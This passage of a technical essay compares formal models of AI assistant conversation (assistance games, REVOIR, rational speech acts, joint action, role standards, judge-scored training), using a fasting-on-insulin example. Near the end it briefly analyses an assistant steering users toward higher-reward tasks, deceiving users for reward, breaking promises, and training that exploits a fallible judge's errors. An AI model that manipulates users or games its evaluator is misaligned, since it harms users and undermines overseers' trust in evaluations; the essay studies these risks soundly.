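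A range of scores has the same limitation as a single score because it comes from the same comparisons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons cannot determine the means and standard deviations in the formula above. As with single scores, adding the same constant to every mean changes no prediction, and neither does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. Two additional questions about whether each response exceeds a fixed standard would determine both the constant and the multiplier, much as the safety labels in Safe RLHF fix the zero point of its cost model.

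The ranges also contain no information about individuals. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) notes that the model learns a separate distribution for each response and does not record which choices came from the same person. If two diets each harm 5% of users, the ranges are the same whether or not the diets harm the same people. Offering both diets as alternatives helps only if they harm different people.

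### Warnings for every reader

The assistant can also add a warning to the text. If a share $h$ of insulin users heed it, the average cost of the answer about fasting falls from 2 to $2(1-h)$, which is within a budget of 1 if $h$ is at least one half. The assistant does not need a profile of the user, and a cost function that takes only the text as input can give the safer version a lower cost. This is the best argument for judging texts without considering who reads them, because a developer usually has some choice about the text.

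The warning has to come early enough and be specific enough to work. In the case of the 17-year-old, the caveat mentioned disordered eating, but it came after the instructions it was meant to restrict. A two-day fast can be dangerous during pregnancy, with kidney disease or after an eating disorder, but each extra warning makes the others easier to overlook. With the earlier figures, a longer list that lowered $h$ from 80% to 60% would reduce the answer's average value by $2.05 \times 0.2 = 0.41$, about four times the loss from asking a question. The added warnings would have to benefit other readers by at least that much to make up for it.

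## Other formal models of conversation

Whether a warning works depends on who reads it, how they interpret it and what they do next. An MDP compresses all of this into transition probabilities, while several other models describe the person in more detail. The important questions about each are what it adds, what a developer must know about people to use it, whether it can handle free text, and whether anyone has made it work.

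### A game with a shared reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined what researchers now call an assistance game. It has two players, a human H and a robot R. At each step both see the state $s_t$ and choose actions $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$, and both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the human wants. Only the human sees $\theta$, and it stays fixed throughout the game. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value. A solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected return:

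$$\max_{\pi^H,\,\pi^R} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

Because the robot and the human receive the same reward, the robot benefits from learning about $\theta$, and the human benefits from teaching the robot. Earlier methods for inferring rewards from behaviour assumed that people act as if no robot were there.

One of their examples shows why that assumption fails. A person makes two office supplies, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta = 0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two staples. But after seeing two staples, the robot would make 90 more, worth 45.9. After seeing one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one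 of each, the person loses 0.02 on their own output and gains 4.1 on the robot's. A robot that took the demonstration as the person's best possible output would wrongly conclude that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

The fasting question works similarly. With the earlier figures, a direct answer is worth 1 to a healthy user and −40 to one on insulin, and a question costs 0.1. Suppose the 5% who take insulin always say so in their first message, also at a cost of 0.1. The assistant can then assume that users who don't mention insulin are healthy and answer them directly. The average value is $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.995$, compared with 0.9 from asking everyone.

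This plan depends on users doing their part. If only a share $v$ of insulin users volunteer that they use insulin, the plan's value is $-1.05 + 2.045v$, or about −0.03 when half of them do. If people answer truthfully when asked, asking everyone is better unless $v$ is above about 95%. The best pair of policies is therefore a poor guide for an assistant whose users have never agreed to it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that one can find the best pair of policies by solving a single-agent POMDP, in which an imaginary coordinator instructs both players. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of $\theta$. But the proof assumes that someone can program the human as well as the robot, which they acknowledge is "clearly infeasible in reality".

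Solving the model also takes a lot of computation, because the coordinator has to specify what the human would do for every possible $\theta$. With 10 human actions and 20 possible goals, there are $10^{20}$ possible instructions at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential growth by using the fact that the human has full information. The method also allows for people who do not act perfectly rationally.

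### Helping to build an unknown house

For years, researchers tested assistance games only on small grids with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested them in a version of the building game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person sees the plan. Both can move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells and place or break blocks. Each correct change earns a shared reward of 1, and each incorrect one loses 1.

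They started with a fixed model of the human builder and trained the assistant with PPO, the standard algorithm from early RLHF. The assistant learned to build almost nothing, because early in training most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, and much of the remaining reward depended on what the builder did.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. A neural network takes the history of the game and outputs a probability for each action, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of which block belongs in each cell, and a prediction of the human's next action. A search program uses the block and human-action predictions to simulate possible futures before each move, much as AlphaZero does for chess. On new houses, the simulated builder working alone made 200 block changes and finished 70.8% of the house. With AssistanceZero, the builder made 158 changes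 and the pair finished 79.8%. The assistant contributed 27 percentage points of that total, compared with 7 for the best PPO variant.

Laidlaw and colleagues ran a separate study to choose the human model. They recorded 18 sessions with five people and compared eight models of how people build. The table shows four of these models. Lower prediction error is better.

| Model of the builder | Error in predicting people's actions | Share of the house built after 10 minutes |
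|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Maximises reward, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates the recordings and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising builders worked much faster than people but predicted their actions badly. The pure imitator predicted single actions best but fell behind as its small errors accumulated. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their final assistant with the builder that combined imitation and planning.

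Real players then built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate expert help. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the expert's at 4.0 and the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of block changes players had to make. When a player broke one misplaced block, AssistanceZero often removed the others.

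The imitation baseline is weak because an expert helped in only half of the 18 recorded sessions. The experiment also has no RLHF baseline, since raters would struggle to say whether a step left was better than a step up. Still, it shows that a large assistance game can be solved well enough to help real people, at least when a program can count correct blocks.

Laidlaw and colleagues only sketch a method for chat. Messages would be the actions, written task descriptions would serve as $\theta$, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the task was complete. They argue that this would reduce the incentive to deceive, because a judge that knew the task would still give a low score to an assistant that fooled the user. This argument holds only if the judge is hard to fool and the task description includes whatever makes an answer dangerous, which for the fasting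 question is the user's medication.

### Calculating the value of a question

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply assistance games directly to language. The state contains the conversation and, where there is one, an outside world such as a kitchen. The hidden $\theta$ is a description of the user's intent in ordinary words. Their method, REVOIR, needs no training and repeats three steps at each turn:

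1. A language model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores serve as a belief.
2. The program estimates the value of acting now, $V^{\text{act}}$. To estimate the value of asking, $V^{\text{ask}}$, it has a language model play the user under each hypothesis, updates the belief after each simulated answer, and scores the best action that would follow, less the cost of the question and answer.
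3. It asks if $V^{\text{ask}} > V^{\text{act}}$ and otherwise acts.

With the fasting figures, the best immediate action is to refuse, which gives $V^{\text{act}} = 0$. Asking gives $V^{\text{ask}} = 0.9$, so the assistant asks. An assistant that only tried to reduce its uncertainty might instead ask about the user's reasons for fasting, even if no answer would change the advice.

The first test used a dataset of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with a list of possible meanings. When the assistant's answer ended the conversation, REVOIR gave more correct answers than general prompting methods. Two rules based on uncertainty came close, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. Letting the model reason longer did not help much, and above a low level of effort the model rarely asked for clarification.

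In a second version, the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. This adds a benefit to answering, because even a wrong answer may prompt the user to say what they meant. In a comparison using Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR was the only method whose total number of questions and corrections fell with this change.

The other test was a simulated household with over 230 objects, where the assistant had to cook in line with the user's preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users like those in the examples and 56.0% for new ones. A model fine-tuned for the task reached 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without examples, REVOIR scored 51.5% and 49.5%. This was roughly the same as a policy of always asking, but REVOIR asked only about one eleventh as many questions.

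All of these users were language models. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made their test more realistic by giving the assistant a different user model from the one in the test, but they say the next step is to test with real users. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only when followed by a second one.

Two further problems matter for safety. First, the program can see value in asking about insulin only if insulin appears among its hypotheses, and in the ambiguous-question test it kept just five. If those were five people drawn at random from those who ask about fasting, the chance of including anyone on insulin would be 23%. A language model asked for different possibilities may do better, but nobody has measured this for rare dangers. Second, the program may rely too much on users to correct wrong answers. A user who meant the women's basketball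 team will notice an answer about the men's team, but a user on insulin may believe the reassuring answer and start the fast. If the user model assumes that all such users object in time, acting is worth 0.995 and the assistant doesn't ask.

### What a listener takes from a sentence

Assistance games don't explain how words come to carry information about $\theta$. David Lewis addressed this in *Convention* (1969). He began with Paul Revere's lantern code, "one if by land, two if by sea" (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020, *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) gives the general form, the signalling game, in which a sender sees the state of the world, a receiver acts, and both want the action to fit the state.

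With two states, two signals and two actions, the sender has four possible rules and so does the receiver. Of the 16 combinations, only Revere's code and the same code with the numbers swapped always succeed. One lantern means "land" only because sender and receiver both treat it that way. On Lewis's account, such a code can exist without an agreement, because it persists once each side expects the other to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell's objection that speechless elders could hardly have met to decide what to call a cow, but on Lewis's account they did not need to meet.

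A signalling game explains why a code is stable but not what a listener should make of an unfamiliar sentence, or of something the speaker left out. Rational speech act models address this. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, assume that a listener works out what a speaker $r$ had in mind from a word $w$ by Bayes' rule, and that speakers prefer specific words:

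$$P(r \mid w) = \frac{P(w \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(w \mid r')\,P(r')}, \qquad P(w \mid r) = \frac{1/|w|}{\sum_{w'} 1/|w'|}$$

Here $r$ is the intended meaning, $|w|$ is the number of meanings that the word $w$ is true of, and the last sum is over the words that are true of $r$.

Suppose a user has told the assistant that they take insulin, and the user thinks there is a 50% chance that fasting on insulin is dangerous. The assistant could write "A short fast is usually safe", which is true whether or not fasting on insulin is dangerous, or "Fasting on insulin is dangerous", which is true only if it is. The first sentence has a weight of 1/2 and the second has a weight of 1.

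| Possible fact | Chance of writing "usually safe" | User's belief before | User's belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting on insulin is dangerous | $\frac{1/2}{1/2+1} = \frac13$ | 50% | 25% |
| It is not dangerous | 1, because the other sentence is false | 50% | 75% |

A reader who took the sentence literally would stay at 50%, because it is compatible with both facts. The reader in this example instead reasons that the assistant would probably have mentioned a danger, and so lowers their estimate of the fast's risk. If the user goes ahead whenever the risk seems below 30%, a true sentence has caused the harm. A cost function for this sentence must therefore include a model of what readers infer from it.

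The result also depends on what the user thinks the assistant knows. If the user has not mentioned insulin and realises that the assistant is answering for people in general, they learn nothing about insulin from the missing warning, so their belief stays at 50%.

Frank and Goodman tested the formula with sets of three objects that differed in features such as colour and shape. They asked 206 people which word a speaker would use for an object, and 263 people which object a speaker meant by a word. A separate group supplied the prior by betting on which object a speaker meant by an unknown word. The model's predictions correlated with people's bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. The listener correlation was 0.87 when predictions of 0 and 100 were excluded. This is strong evidence about people choosing between a few one-word descriptions. Goodman and Frank report in *Pragmatic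 Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* that later versions also cover irony, hyperbole and metaphor by letting the listener reason about the speaker's goals.

For free text, nobody can list every sentence the speaker might have written. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to estimate how likely a person with a given plan would be to write an instruction. In one example, someone puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", so the assistant should bring three of each. In a puzzle with keys, doors and four possible goals, the paper's assistant chose the right action 97% of the time, compared with 65% for the better of two assistants that took instructions literally. Its judgments about the goal correlated at 0.93 with the average judgments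 of 100 human raters.

The assistant had to check every possible goal, which works for four gems but not for everything a chat user might want. It updates its belief about the person's goal from what the person does and says, but not from its own actions, and this part of the method does carry over to chat. Otherwise the assistant might treat its own inaction as evidence that the person didn't need help. Chat models make a similar mistake when they build on their own early guesses as if the user had confirmed them.

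### Conversation as joint action

The psychologist Herbert Clark described conversation in *Using Language* (1996) as something people do together, like a duet. *Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) uses this account to criticise AI agents that plan privately and use language only to take instructions and report results. In its opening example, one agent writes "Schedule it for 2 PM" and another replies "Confirmed". Both understand the words, but the meeting fails because they are in different time zones.

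Their account has three main parts. Common ground is what both sides have publicly established well enough for their present purpose. Repair is noticing and correcting a misunderstanding. Commitments are what each side has undertaken to do. A statement enters the common ground only after one side presents it and the other gives some sign of accepting it. People can therefore speak briefly when they share a lot of common ground and can easily correct mistakes.

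A belief about the user doesn't capture this, because common ground involves both sides. Suppose a user mentions insulin early in a long conversation and the software later drops that message. The user assumes the assistant still knows. When the assistant writes "A short fast is usually safe", the user makes the inference in the table and becomes less worried, although the warning is missing only because the message was dropped. Had the assistant written "for someone not on medication", the user could have noticed the error and corrected it.

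Part of this is easy to formalise. A program can keep a list of accepted statements in the state and add each one once both sides have confirmed it. İnan and colleagues recommend something similar, based on older dialogue systems that stored private beliefs and shared commitments separately. Deciding what counts as acceptance is harder, because "OK" can mean that the user agrees, has read the message or wants to stop talking.

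Commitments raise a different problem. If an assistant that maximises reward promises to mention any risk it finds, it will keep the promise only while doing so gives it the most reward. A designer could add a penalty for breaking the promise, but would then need to choose the penalty and specify when the promise no longer binds. *Dialogue is the Plan* gives no reward, transition model or algorithm for this. İnan and colleagues describe the paper as conceptual, and it assumes that both sides act in good faith.

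İnan and colleagues suggest asking for clarification whenever uncertainty about the other side's intent exceeds a threshold. The REVOIR results are evidence against this rule, since an uncertainty threshold led to more questions without better answers. But REVOIR measured finished tasks, and İnan and colleagues also want to measure whether the two sides reached an understanding on the way. An assistant that guesses correctly would finish the task without reaching that understanding.

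### Standards that belong to a role

A user's preferences can change, conflict or be missing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes judging a general-purpose assistant by the ideal of a good assistant instead. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what the person wants or pretend that hard choices have an obvious best answer. It helps the person develop their values without manipulation, and it respects other people. By this standard, constant flattery is bad even if the user comes to enjoy it.

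The paper argues that RLHF already works partly like this. Raters usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally want it, so their choices are evidence about a standard for the job.

It also explains why a separate reward for each kind of task is not enough. Let $c_t$ be the context at step $t$, such as the user's current instruction. If the assistant maximises the total

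$$U = \sum_t R(s_t, c_t)$$

it gains by moving the user into contexts that pay more. Suppose it earns 9 on average for correcting grammar and 5 for criticising an argument. A user who wants five of each produces a total of 70. If the assistant steers the user towards grammar every time, it earns 90, even though it does each task equally well in both cases.

The proposed remedy is to leave some outcomes unranked. The assistant compares two conversations only if they have the same sequence of contexts, so it tries to do each task well but has no preference between the totals of 70 and 90. This gives up the single reward, because any reward that assigns a number to every conversation ranks all of them. According to the paper, it is unclear how to build such preferences into a system at scale. A designer would also need to decide whether a change of context came from the user or from the assistant's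 own suggestion.

A simpler way to apply a role's standards is to write them down and have a person or a language model judge whole conversations against them. The judge can detect that two individually harmless answers are dangerous together, or that an early question made later advice safe. It can also report on each standard separately. For example, if one answer about fasting gives a full warning but is too long, and another is brief but omits the warning, a developer can reject the second without deciding how much extra length a warning justifies.

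Training usually needs a number, which brings back several earlier problems. If the developer averages the scores for each principle, a high score for brevity can again offset a missing warning. Giving a single score at the end brings back the credit assignment problem and the difficulty of learning a reward on transcripts from limited examples. The judge also still can't see what the user left out.

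Because training samples many answers, it can also find and reinforce the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 5% of bad answers, independently each time. If a model writes 64 bad answers to one prompt, the chance that at least one passes is 96%, and training then makes answers like it more common. In the REVOIR study, human annotators agreed with the automatic score for answer quality in 41 of 57 cases. That may be good enough to compare two methods on average, but training on the score could reinforce mistakes like those in the other 16 cases.

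### The same mathematics with the user held fixed

A defender of the standard model can reply that many of these alternatives are POMDPs under another name. Take an assistance game and fix the human's policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$. The human's choice is then one more source of randomness:

$$p(s' \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$$

Averaging the reward over $a^H$ in the same way leaves a problem with one agent, a hidden $\theta$ and a fixed reward function. Laidlaw and colleagues, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues all rely on this step. The same description fits the earlier methods that train an assistant with a simulated user who has a hidden goal. Because a POMDP is an MDP over beliefs or histories, the mathematics is the same as for the thermostat.

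The reply also applies to signalling games and rational speech acts. If the sender's code is fixed, the receiver has an ordinary inference problem. When the assistant writes "usually safe", what the reader infers from the phrase is part of the transition to the reader's next action. Common ground can also be included in the model, as long as someone can write it into the state and specify how users react to it. A judge's score is a reward on finished conversations.

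Reducing conversation to a POMDP by fixing the user's policy leaves out the question of which code the two sides should adopt, because the code is then given as part of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' coordinator chooses both policies, and that problem is also a POMDP, but its solution helps only if people follow the policy chosen for them. A fixed user policy can include reactions to earlier messages in the conversation, but it becomes outdated if people learn a new way of talking to assistants after release. The reduction also can't handle unranked outcomes, because a POMDP maximises a single expected value. It covers the obligations that a promise creates only after someone has turned them into rewards or constraints.

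Even where the reply succeeds, the choice of model makes a practical difference. PPO and AssistanceZero were given the same POMDP and the same simulated builder, but only AssistanceZero, which predicts the goal and the human's actions separately, helped much. Its designers knew what to predict because they had described the user as a person with a goal. Under the reduction, the developer must also find $\pi_H$, and chat logs may not be enough to find it, since they don't show how many users take insulin without mentioning it.

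| Model | What it adds | What a developer must know about people | Free text | Made to work | A POMDP once the user is fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | A user who teaches, and an assistant that gains from learning the goal | The possible goals, and how people act and speak given each one | Yes, if language models propose goals and simulate users | With real people in Minecraft; in language, with simulated users | Yes |
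| Signalling game | Meaning as a match between sender and receiver | Which code people use | Not in its basic form | As a theory of simple codes | Yes, but the choice of code drops out |
| Rational speech acts | What a reader infers from a sentence and from omissions | What people believe beforehand, and what else they think the speaker could have said | Partly, with a language model scoring sentences | Predicts people's choices among a few words; helps in small simulated tasks | Yes |
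| Joint action | Common ground, repair and commitments | What counts as acceptance, and what a promise requires | Describes it, but without a complete algorithm | Parts of it, in older dialogue systems | Only the parts that someone can write into the state and reward |
| Role standards with unranked outcomes | No incentive to steer users towards easier tasks | What a good assistant does, and where one context ends | Possible in principle | Not at scale | No |
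| Written principles with a judge's score | Judgment of whole conversations, one principle at a time | Which principles matter, and facts about the user that the transcript omits | Yes | For evaluation; as a training reward it can be exploited | Yes, once the judgment is a single number |
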